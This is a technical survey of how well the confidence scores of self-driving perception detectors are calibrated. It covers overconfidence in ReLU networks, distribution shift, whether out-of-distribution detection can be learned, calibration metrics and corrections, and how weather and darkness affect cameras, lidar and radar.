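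The proof relies on such a network being linear in pieces. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, every layer only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own linear functions. These regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. A straight line running outwards from the origin therefore cannot leave a region and come back, so it eventually stays in one. In that last region, every logit changes at a fixed rate along the line, and the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin.

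Suppose the pedestrian logit there is 0.3α, the cyclist logit 0.2α and the background logit 0.1α. At α = 10, the pedestrian logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 2, and softmax gives the pedestrian class a probability of 0.67. This rises to 0.99 at α = 50 and 0.99995 at α = 100. Rates of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 produce the same probabilities, even though the evidence for every class now falls as α grows. Sigmoids would send all three scores towards 0 with these negative rates and towards 1 with the positive ones.

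The theorem requires that no two classes have logits with the same linear part in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. It holds for "almost any input", excluding only the directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate of logit growth. The proof also covers networks with convolutions, pooling and shortcut connections between layers. Temperature scaling does not prevent the effect, because dividing the logits by a constant only means that α has to be larger. Letting the classifier refuse uncertain cases doesn't help either, because its confidence on these inputs is close to the maximum.

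Radial basis function networks behave differently. Like the kernel machines discussed earlier, they add up similarities that shrink with distance, and Hein and colleagues prove that their scores become nearly equal far from all training examples. With four classes, a similarity of exp(−d²) and coefficients that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, their formula puts every score between 0.20 and 0.30 once the nearest training example is slightly more than 2 units away. Hein and colleagues call a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

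Using several ReLU networks together does not solve this problem. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves, under similar assumptions, that several common uncertainty measures computed from a group of such classifiers settle at a fixed value as the input moves away from the training data, so measured uncertainty eventually stops rising with distance.

The theorem does not cover transformers, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and so is not piecewise linear. It does not cover smooth units either, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn against assuming that results about ReLUs carry over to smooth units. They found that the output of a GELU network diverged from the correct values on both sides, even though a single GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, flattens out on one side.

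### What changes when the input is a camera image

A camera image cannot be scaled without limit because its pixel values have a maximum. If the maximum is 255 and the image's brightest value is 200, that value reaches the maximum at α = 1.275. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, and they tested what happens instead.

Researchers trained networks on four collections of small pictures, fed them random noise, and scaled the noise up until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on photographs. The researchers then made the scaled noise into valid images by cutting every value back to the permitted range. In each of the four cases, at least 98.7% of these images still got a confidence above 95%, so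 a limited pixel range alone does not prevent high confidence on noise. But at a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, which makes these images unlike any real street scene.

Ordinary pictures of things outside the training classes are closer to what a self-driving car encounters. The network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had a mean confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of its ten classes and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the new photographs of its classes also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

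Hein and colleagues then added noise images to the training data and penalised high confidence on them, including on the most confidently classified image they could find near each one. Mean confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.11 on such worst-case noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on images of house numbers. It stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs similar to the training set but with different classes. Of these tests, CIFAR-100 comes closest to a mattress on a road, because the kind of picture is familiar and only the object is new.

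Softmax scores can be poor probabilities and still be useful for ranking images by how familiar they are. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) advises against reading the scores directly as confidence, but finds that they are generally lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that softmax confidence can score from 75% to 99% at telling the two apart, depending on the dataset and network, even though softmax has no obvious mechanism for doing so. Neither result shows what share of objects with a pedestrian score of 0.84 are pedestrians.

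### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. The appearance of the inputs can change while the classes stay the same, as when a detector trained on sunny scenes receives an image of a pedestrian in falling snow. Classes can become more or less common, as when a car leaves the city for a motorway. The set of classes can also change, as when there is a mattress in the road and none of the network's labels fits it.

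If x is the image and y is its class, a pure shift in appearance changes p(x) but not p(y|x), the probability of each class given the image. A pure shift in class frequency changes p(y) but not p(x|y), the distribution of images within each class. When the set of classes shifts, y takes values outside the training labels.

"Out-of-distribution" can refer to both unfamiliar classes and unfamiliar scenarios, as it does in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025). The difference matters for a car because it should still label a pedestrian in the snow "pedestrian", and a method that flags everything unusual would flag that pedestrian too.

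Theory gives some reason to expect a detector to cope with a change in appearance. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a guarantee that applies when training and test inputs roughly overlap in the features that both the learned rule and the correct rule depend on. All other features may change in any way. If a detector relies on the outline of a body, and outlines in snow are like those in the training images, white ground does no harm, but the guarantee no longer applies if the detector also relies on grey asphalt. In practice, it is difficult to find out which features a network with millions of weights depends on.

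Rocha and colleagues take the stricter view that a model generalises outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Suppose a ReLU network approximates x² with straight pieces, and the last piece runs from 9 at x = 3 to 16 at x = 4. Beyond the training data, the network continues along the same line and outputs 44 at x = 8, where the correct value is 64.

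In one artificial test, a model that had recovered the exact formula could determine the answers to 56.3% of the questions far from the training data. Groups of neural networks gave wrong answers to those questions with high confidence, while distance-based measures assigned the questions the highest uncertainty. No such formula exists for what a pedestrian looks like, so the strict criterion is hard to apply to driving. The test still shows that distance from the training data and the chance of an error are different quantities, which matters for the nearest-neighbour methods described earlier.

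### When pedestrians become rarer

A change in frequency alone can make a good score badly wrong. Suppose 95% of pedestrian boxes and 5% of other boxes have a certain appearance. The likelihood ratio is 95/5 = 19. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before seeing the box by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If pedestrians make up half the cases, the odds that the object is a pedestrian rise from 1:1 to 19:1, a probability of 0.95. If they make up 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 1:1, a probability of 0.50. Counting gives the same answers. Among 1,000 boxes with 500 pedestrians, 475 pedestrians and 25 other objects have this appearance. Among 1,000 boxes with 50 pedestrians, 47.5 pedestrians and 47.5 other objects have it.

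A detector trained on the balanced set gives 0.95 in both places because it receives the same pixels. It is still as good at telling pedestrians from other objects, and it ranks the boxes in the same order.

An engineer who knows a class's new frequency can correct its score. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a logit difference of ln 19, or 2.94. If the class's frequency falls from half to 5%, the correction subtracts 2.94, leaving 0, which is a probability of 0.50. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it divides the logit difference by a positive number, so the result stays above 0.

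The frequency of pedestrians changes from one street to the next. Pedestrian scores that match the frequencies over a whole test set can still be too low outside a school and too high on a motorway. Correcting the scores for the local frequency assumes that pedestrians look the same in both places, but many of those on a motorway may be road workers in reflective clothing or drivers standing next to broken-down cars.

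### Noise in the scene and missing training data

A distant object in the rain may cover so few pixels that a pedestrian and a signpost would look the same. If half of such shapes are pedestrians, 0.5 is the right score for "pedestrian", and more training images would not improve it. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It goes down when the car gets closer or uses a better sensor.

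Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data. A cargo tricycle ten metres away in full daylight may look sharp in the image and still get 0.5 for "cyclist", because the training set contained no cargo tricycles. A closer look may not help, but adding a few hundred labelled examples to the training set probably would.

Both cases give the same 0.5, so later software cannot use the number to decide whether to wait for a clearer view or stop relying on the label. Missing training data can also lead to a high score. Training sets the scores only for inputs in the training set. For other inputs, the score is whatever the trained weights produce, which may be 0.5 for the tricycle and 0.95 for the mattress.

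One way to separate the two is to train several networks from different random starting weights. Suppose four networks each give the blurred figure 0.5, but give the tricycle 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the networks disagree only about the tricycle. A standard measure of this disagreement is the entropy of the average score minus the average entropy of the individual scores, where the entropy of a score p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 for the blurred figure and 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 for the tricycle.

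The method depends on the networks disagreeing about unfamiliar objects. They usually learn from the same images and may make the same mistakes, in which case they disagree little and the error remains. The method also multiplies the computation the car must do for each image.

### Can a system learn to recognise what it has never seen?

The methods so far all rely on unfamiliar objects producing some signal, such as low logits or disagreement between networks. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any method is guaranteed to succeed when it learns from familiar classes alone. In their setting, an unknown share of the inputs after training belongs to new classes, and the algorithm has to flag those inputs and classify the rest. The task is learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible with the rules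 it can choose from as the number of training examples grows. The same rate of improvement has to hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

With no restriction on these combinations, the task is not learnable. One obstacle is overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar object can produce the same image. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar inputs are identical dark blobs, and a rule sorts everything else perfectly. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, accepting the blobs as familiar causes errors on 1% of all inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 9%. If nine in ten are unfamiliar, the figures are reversed. The better choice therefore depends on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, which the training data do not contain.

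Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition. The lowest possible error on a mixture must equal the weighted average of the lowest possible errors on its two parts. In the example, accepting everything gives no errors on familiar inputs, and rejecting everything gives none on unfamiliar ones, so the weighted average is 0. But the lowest possible error on an even mixture is 5%, so the condition fails.

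Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, the task can remain unlearnable if the set of rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees that learning works in ordinary classification.

Fang, Li and colleagues find that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detecting unfamiliar inputs is learnable for fully connected ReLU networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible versions, a number with more than four million digits. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), adds that success in this general case requires a model of very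 large capacity, so the finite number of possible images is little help to a real detector.

### Assumptions that make it possible

The more useful positive results apply only to restricted kinds of data. If a fixed minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and the inputs lie within a bounded range, the task is learnable with a suitable set of rules. Fang and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues then approaches the best possible result as the training set grows. The task is also learnable if the data are not concentrated in arbitrarily small regions, some available rule makes no errors, and the set of rules is not too large.

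Fang and colleagues also consider a finite set of possible familiar distributions, which resembles a developer's situation with a few fixed datasets. Learning is then possible exactly when one rule can be nearly optimal for the familiar data and for every kind of unfamiliar data at once. The excess error can shrink almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as many examples would cut it nearly tenfold. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every scenario. They regard it as an open question whether learning is feasible when unfamiliar objects resemble familiar ones.

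Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of success. Under their weaker version, an algorithm must eventually reach any desired accuracy, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the data. Several negative results then become positive:

| Assumption about the data | Learnable in the weaker sense? | Can one fix a sufficient number of examples in advance? |
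|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs also have a known maximum spread |
| No overlap, and a density without abrupt jumps for familiar or unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs also have a known maximum spread |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not with two or more dimensions | No |
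| No overlap, a convex region and a continuous distribution of familiar inputs | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove the 2022 paper's conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever a perfect rule exists. In their counterexample, each rule accepts all numbers from 0 to 1 except one. This set of rules has a VC dimension of 1, but no finite sample of familiar numbers can show which number is the exception. They prove that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no learning method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) under the no-overlap assumption alone. When one input in ten is unfamiliar, this limit is 9%, compared with an error of 10% from accepting every input.

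If the minimum distance is known, the learning method is the earlier nearest-neighbour test, with k = 1 and that distance as the threshold. It can still need an enormous number of examples. Halving each side of a cube gives 8 smaller cubes in three dimensions, but about 10^616 in 2,048 dimensions, the number of values in each feature vector that Sun and colleagues stored. Real images occupy only a small part of such a space, which may be why practical methods do better than the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that real data and benchmarks may have favourable properties that the general theorems do not assume.

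Whether images of different kinds of object always differ by some minimum amount depends partly on how far the objects are from the camera. At 100 metres, a child and a litter bin may produce the same few pixels, and no rule can tell them apart from that image alone. At 20 metres, the two images differ clearly. A person pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags may be hard to classify at any distance, because the image combines some familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

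## Benchmark studies of whether detection scores match how often detections are right

To measure the error in a detector's confidence scores, researchers run it on labelled images, group its detections by confidence, and compare each group's mean confidence with the share of its detections that are correct. The detector is calibrated if the two agree.

Guo and colleagues (2017) showed that modern image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, tend to be more confident than accurate. In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) found that the probabilities from a lidar detector for self-driving cars did not match how often it was right. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) adapted the usual measure of this mismatch from classifiers to detectors.

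### Detection calibration error

The detection calibration error (D-ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct detections, with each group weighted by its size:

D-ECE = (n₁/n) × |c₁ − p₁| + (n₂/n) × |c₂ − p₂| + …

Here n is the total number of detections, n₁ is the number in the first group, c₁ is their mean confidence, and p₁ is the share of them that are correct.

Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes labelled "pedestrian". Sixty have a mean confidence of 0.9, and 48 of these are correct, a share of 0.80. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.6, and 22 are correct, a share of 0.55. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

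A reliability diagram plots the share of correct detections in each group against the group's mean confidence. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, both points lie below it, so the detector is overconfident. If the shares were 1.00 and 0.65 instead, both points would lie above the diagonal and the detector would be underconfident, but D-ECE would still be 8%.

Small groups make the measurement noisy. A perfectly calibrated detector would on average get 54 of the 60 boxes scored 0.9 right, but chance typically moves this count by about two, which produces a gap of about 0.03 between score and accuracy. Küppers and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than eight detections.

 

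*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that recent large models make most of their predictions with high confidence, so grouping predictions into confidence ranges of equal width leaves the low-confidence groups almost empty. One remedy is to set the boundaries so that every group holds the same number of predictions.

### Missed objects, cut-offs and badly placed boxes

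A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no confidence score, so D-ECE does not count it. Küppers and colleagues compare confidence with precision rather than recall because recall would require scores for objects that the detector never reported. In the example, 70 of the 100 boxes are correct. The detector has missed 10 pedestrians if the images contain 80, and 630 if they contain 700, but D-ECE is 8% in both cases.

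The confidence cut-off also affects the result. A cut-off of 0.7 removes the 40 boxes with scores around 0.6, including 22 correctly detected pedestrians. D-ECE rises to 10%, although the network has not changed. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, show that changing the cut-off can reverse a comparison between detectors. One of their five detectors had the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.3 and the best at 0.7.

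Most earlier studies used a cut-off score of 0.3 for every detector. They also calculated average precision from a different set of boxes, the 100 with the highest scores in each image. Kuzucu and colleagues instead choose a cut-off for each detector, using a measure that penalises false detections, missed objects and badly placed boxes. At its own cut-off, the Co-DETR detector found 77.3% of the objects in a set of everyday photographs, and 89.9% of its detections matched an object. The 22.7% of objects that it missed do not affect its calibration error.

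The calibration error also depends on how much a box must overlap the real object to count as correct. Küppers and colleagues tested a detector called R-FCN and measured a D-ECE of 11.7% when the required IoU was 0.6. When they raised it to 0.75, the same boxes with the same scores had a D-ECE of 26.1%.

A location-aware version of the measure (LaECE) grades boxes by how accurately they are placed, instead of only counting them as correct or incorrect. Beemelmanns and colleagues use the position score described earlier and give false detections 0. LaECE then compares each group's mean confidence with its mean position score. If every correct box in the example is half a metre off, each scores 0.75. The groups' mean position scores are then 48 × 0.75 / 60 = 0.60 and 22 × 0.75 / 40 = 0.41, and LaECE is about 26%, compared with a D-ECE of 8%.

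Kuzucu and colleagues use IoU in place of distance, so boxes with a confidence of 0.7 should have an average IoU of 0.7 with the real objects. A single score usually can't give both the chance that a box is correct and how well it fits. When the researchers adjusted a detector's scores to reduce D-ECE, its location-aware error rose from 13.2% to 16.3%.

### Correcting the scores after training

Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained detector's scores with a function fitted on held-out data, which are labelled images not used in training. It leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it takes little computation, but it cannot recover objects that the detector missed. The simplest method, histogram binning, groups detections by score and replaces each score with the share of correct detections in its group. In the earlier example, scores around 0.9 become 0.80 and those around 0.6 become 0.55.

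Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, which engineers usually choose to minimise log loss on the held-out data. With T = 2, the earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and softmax gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The pedestrian score therefore falls from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature above 1 makes the scores more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme.

In a detector with sigmoids, a score of 0.5 comes from a logit of 0, which temperature scaling leaves at 0. If only 30% of the boxes with a score of 0.5 contain pedestrians, temperature scaling cannot correct the score. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the logit by one constant and then adds another. Multiplying by 1 and adding −0.85 changes a score of 0.5 to 0.30 and a score of 0.9 to 0.79.

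Isotonic regression fits a curve of almost any shape, as long as it never falls when the original score rises. Suppose equal numbers of boxes have scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and 40%, 55% and 45% of them are correct. The correct share falls between 0.6 and 0.7, so the method merges these two groups and gives both a score of 0.5. This flexibility requires more data. For the lidar detector of Beemelmanns and colleagues, Platt scaling has 2 constants and isotonic regression has 330. With a separate correction for each of the ten classes, the numbers rise to 20 and 1,364.

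Platt scaling and isotonic regression barely change the order of the boxes within a class, so they have little effect on average precision. Kuzucu and colleagues tested them on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, with everyday photographs from the public COCO collection. Platt scaling reduced D-ECE from 12.8% to 0.9%, and isotonic regression to 1.3%. They then corrected 14 detectors of various designs with isotonic regression. The location-aware errors ranged from 10.6% to 34.4% before the correction and from 6.7% to 8.9% afterwards.

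The held-out images have to resemble those the detector will work on. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on a different photograph collection, D-ECE on COCO was 14.2%, worse than with no correction.

### Good averages that hide opposite errors

Suppose 100 detections have a confidence of 0.8. Fifty are of objects near the car, and 48 of those are correct. The other 50 are of distant objects, and 32 of those are correct. In total, 80 of the 100 are correct, so D-ECE is zero, even though the scores are 16 percentage points too low for nearby objects and 16 points too high for distant ones.

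Real detectors have errors of this kind. *Calib3D* (2024) reports that models that label three-dimensional scenes are often very confident but wrong at middle to far distances. It corrects for this with a temperature that depends on distance. For flat images, heat maps by Küppers and colleagues show larger errors near the edges, where a pedestrian stepping into the road may first appear.

Küppers and colleagues therefore group detections by the position, width and height of the box as well as by confidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists four versions of the resulting measure, which use confidence alone, confidence with position, confidence with size, or all three.

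With the single-stage detector SSD, histogram binning by confidence alone reduced the ordinary D-ECE from 6.6% to 1.3%. But the version of D-ECE that also groups boxes by width and height only fell from 11.4% to 10.7%, so large errors remained for boxes of particular sizes. A correction that took box size into account reduced this second measure to 4.7%.

This finer grouping soon leaves too little data in many groups. Dividing each of the five quantities into five ranges makes 3,125 groups, many of them almost empty. D-ECE values based on different numbers of groups are also not comparable, because with more groups, errors cancel less and noise increases.

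### Calibrating during training and combining networks

Researchers have also tried to improve detectors' calibration during training. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (Munir, 2023) adds a term to the loss that penalises differences between class confidence and precision. In the COCO comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues, this method had a D-ECE of 9.8%. The best training-time method, Cal-DETR, had 8.7%, compared with 0.9% for Platt scaling.

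Kuzucu and colleagues argue that weak baselines had made training-time methods look better than they were. On Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, earlier work reported a D-ECE of 13.8% for ordinary Deformable DETR and 8.4% for Cal-DETR. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both for longer and on larger images, these figures fell to 2.9% and 4.0%, so the ordinary detector was better calibrated.

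Kuzucu and colleagues were promoting their own post-hoc methods, but Beemelmanns and colleagues later obtained a similar result. Two training-time methods gave their camera detector D-ECEs of 9.3% and 9.6%, worse than the 8.6% from ordinary training. Both methods were designed for flat images, which may have put them at a disadvantage with three-dimensional boxes.

Another approach is to combine several sets of predictions. They can come from an ensemble, the earlier method of training several networks, or from dropout sampling, which runs one network several times and switches off a random share of its units each time. With a classifier, the software can average the scores directly, but with a detector it first has to match the boxes that refer to the same object.

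The method of merging detections from several networks can greatly change the score. Suppose two of six networks detect a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9 and the other four detect nothing. Averaging the scores, with each missing detection counted as zero, gives 0.3. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) favours a score that reflects agreement across the whole ensemble, but it also describes a method that keeps only the most confident box, which would give 0.9 here.

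Beemelmanns and colleagues tested an ensemble of six networks and dropout sampling with six runs. They grouped nearby boxes of the same class, discarded boxes without a partner and averaged the scores in each group. Neither method improved calibration:

| Method | Camera D-ECE | Camera mAP | Lidar D-ECE | Lidar mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 8.6% | 38.3% | 15.5% | 54.5% |
| Dropout sampling | 9.5% | 36.9% | 16.5% | 51.8% |
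| Ensemble | 9.1% | 33.2% | 16.0% | 50.8% |

They attribute this to crowded scenes, where the grouping step merges neighbouring traffic cones or barriers into one object. Using twelve networks or runs did not help. Averaging only the boxes in a group may also have kept scores too high, because networks that produced no box did not lower the average. The results are stronger evidence against this way of merging boxes than against ensembles in general.

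### Calibration in unfamiliar conditions

A correction fitted on clear images may not work in fog or in a new city. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) introduced a single test that covers calibration, changed conditions and the rejection of unsuitable images. A detector has to give accurate and calibrated detections on ordinary and moderately degraded images. It may reject severely degraded images, and it must reject any image that contains no object from its training classes.

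One way to decide whether to reject an image is to subtract each of the three highest detection confidences from 1 and average the results. Confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give an uncertainty of 0.2. For Faster R-CNN trained on driving images, an image containing none of the training classes had higher uncertainty than an ordinary image in 97.3% of comparisons. Noticing a mattress among ordinary cars is harder, because the cars would still produce confident detections.

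Kuzucu and colleagues fitted corrections to detection scores using ordinary Cityscapes images, then tested them on altered versions of the same scenes. One correction, isotonic regression, reduced the location-aware error from 20.3% to 9.0% on ordinary images, from 18.5% to 10.0% in added fog, and from 21.4% to 16.4% under a wider range of image corruptions.

These are averages over groups of detections. For individual boxes, the average gap between confidence and IoU fell only from 26.0% to 23.7% on ordinary images, and rose from 25.6% to 25.8% on the corrupted ones. If two boxes of the same class have the same confidence, a correction based on confidence alone gives them the same new score, even if one fits much better.

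Beemelmanns and colleagues (May 2026) ran a more detailed test on three-dimensional driving data. They trained a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, fitted the corrections on 40% of its validation set and tested on the remaining 60%. To test changed conditions, they used MultiCorrupt, a benchmark with ten kinds of camera and lidar corruption at three severity levels. Their detailed results cover five corruptions for the camera (snow, fog, motion blur, excessive brightness and darkness) and six for lidar, including missing laser beams and misaligned sensor data.

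Beemelmanns and colleagues also added a measure of familiarity to the standard corrections. They collected the object queries that led to correct detections in the training images and modelled their density for each class. A new query has a high density if it lies where these training queries were common. Their density-aware version of isotonic regression combines this density with the confidence in a weighted sum and fits the curve to that sum, so two objects with the same confidence can get different corrected scores.

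The table shows D-ECE averaged over the object classes and over confidence cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60:

| Correction | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Isotonic, one curve for all classes | 7.5% | 12.0% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Temperature scaling, per class | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Platt scaling, per class | 4.0% | 8.0% | 2.3% | 7.0% |
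| Isotonic, per class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Density-aware isotonic, per class | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Class-wise isotonic regression reduces the calibration error under corruption from 13.0% to 7.4% for the camera and from 22.5% to 7.1% for lidar. The corrected camera scores are better calibrated in corrupted images than the uncorrected scores are in ordinary ones. Using one curve for all classes reduces the camera error under corruption only from 13.0% to 12.0%. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that the calibration of post-hoc methods under corruption is "close to that of the uncalibrated model", which fits this camera result but not the class-wise results.

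The corrections lose much of their accuracy under corruption, with the camera error for class-wise isotonic regression rising from 3.0% to 7.4%. But separate curves for each class help far more than the density measure, which lowers the error under corruption by only another 0.2 percentage points. Most of that gain comes from dark images, where the error falls from 8.4% to 6.5%. The error rises from 5.9% to 6.9% in fog and from 6.3% to 6.7% with motion blur. Averaged over the four camera corruptions other than darkness, plain isotonic regression is slightly better, at 7.2% compared with 7.4%.

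The density measure helps more with the location-aware error, which falls from 24.3% to 22.2% for the camera detector on corrupted images. Beemelmanns and colleagues also trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore, where D-ECE was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with class-wise isotonic regression and 3.6% with the density-aware version. The improvement is substantial, but it was tested on only one pair of cities and in one direction.

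Estimating the density takes 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on a data-centre graphics chip. A simpler density model takes 0.6 milliseconds, but with it the camera detector's error under corruption is 7.43%, almost the same as the 7.45% with plain isotonic regression.

The detectors also estimate the error in each box's position. If a detector gives a standard deviation of half a metre for one coordinate, about 68% of such boxes should have a true value within half a metre of the estimate. Beemelmanns and colleagues measure the average gap between the expected and actual shares over all such ranges. For the position of camera boxes, class-wise temperature scaling reduces this gap from 4.4% to 1.7% on ordinary images and from 5.1% to 3.8% on corrupted ones. With the density measure, the gaps are 1.5% and 3.5%.

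All these studies use public data and research models. Production cars have different sensors, training data and software, so their calibration errors could be larger or smaller. The corruptions are computer-generated, and the tests evaluate detections before a tracker combines them over time. The studies do not estimate how often a car on the road acts on a wrong score.

### Calibrating the scores of the other classes

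D-ECE checks only the score of the class that the detector reports. Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes as pedestrians with a confidence of 0.6 and gives each a cyclist score of 0.3. If 60 are pedestrians and 10 are cyclists, D-ECE is zero, although the cyclist score is three times as high as it should be. This error matters if the car uses both scores to predict where the object might go.

Schröder, Schlüter and Lienkamp (2025), in *Calibrating the Full Predictive Class Distribution of 3D Object Detectors*, developed a measure that also covers the scores of these secondary classes. They tested two additional loss terms, one for the highest-scoring class and one for all class scores. For two lidar detectors, CenterPoint and PillarNet, combining the loss term for all classes with isotonic regression gave the best results. Training-time calibration may therefore still be useful alongside a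 post-hoc correction, even though it did poorly as an alternative to one in the earlier comparisons. With a third detector, DSVT-Pillar, the same combination could not calibrate the highest-scoring class and the secondary classes at the same time.

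## Experiments with darkness, weather, occlusion and new places

Experiments in darkness or fog mostly report average precision or the miss rate (1 minus recall), because calibration error doesn't count the pedestrians that a detector misses.

### What each condition does to an image

A camera pixel counts the photons (particles of light) that reach it during the exposure. This count varies randomly by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day varies by about 100, or 1%, and one that collects 100 at night varies by about 10, or 10%. If a dark coat differs in brightness from the wall behind it by less than 10% at night, the noise can hide the coat's outline. Amplifying the signal brightens the image but amplifies the noise too.

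A longer exposure collects more light but causes motion blur. Suppose an object one metre wide covers 100 pixels at a distance of 10 metres, and the car is turning at 20 degrees per second. During a 1/30-second exposure, the image shifts by about 12 pixels, roughly the width of a pedestrian 40 metres away.

Glare from low sun or oncoming headlights saturates some of the camera's pixels, so they record the same value for any brightness above their limit. Light scattered inside the lens also spreads a haze over neighbouring pixels. If the camera shortens the exposure to compensate, the rest of the scene gets darker.

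Fog droplets scatter an object's light away from the camera and scatter other light towards it. A standard formula for the result is:

observed brightness = true brightness × t + fog brightness × (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here d is the distance in metres and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, t is 0.37 at 50 metres and 0.14 at 100 metres, so fog hides distant objects first. A coat with brightness 40 in front of a wall with brightness 120 differs from it by 80 in clear air, 29 in fog at 50 metres and 11 in fog at 100 metres.

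Falling rain and snow briefly cover small parts of the image. Drops on the lens distort the same patch for many frames. Wet roads reflect headlights, and snow covers kerbs and lane markings.

Occlusion hides some of the features that a detector relies on, such as a pedestrian's legs behind a parked car. In a crowd, the step that removes duplicate boxes can delete the box around one of two overlapping people. Occlusion also delays detection. If a child steps out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h reaches that point in about a second, and the tracker may use part of that second to collect repeated detections.

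Lidar and radar share some of these problems:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Noise, blur, low contrast | Little effect, because it sends out its own light | No effect |
| Glare | Saturated pixels, haze | Sunlight can add noise | No effect |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Weaker echoes, false echoes from droplets | Little effect |
| Heavy rain or snow | Streaks, drops on the lens | False echoes, a wet or dirty window | Some loss of signal |
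| Occlusion | Hidden parts | Hidden parts | Mostly hidden parts |

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so with β = 0.02 only 14% of its light remains after a round trip to an object 50 metres away, even before other losses. Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet. These waves pass through fog with little loss, but they give only a coarse outline of an object.

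### Altered images and real recordings

Researchers can test a detector in fog by adding artificial fog to clear images or by collecting images taken in real fog. Adding fog leaves the street, objects and labels unchanged, so any drop in accuracy is due to the fog. Simulations are less realistic, though, because simulated fog often has the same density everywhere, artificial snowflakes don't melt on the lens, and a darkened daytime image lacks lit street lamps.

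Real recordings include all these effects, but they also differ in other ways. For example, images taken at night may show different streets and fewer pedestrians than images taken by day. The people who draw the boxes may also overlook a dark figure. The scoring then counts a correct detection of that figure as false and does not penalize a detector that misses it.

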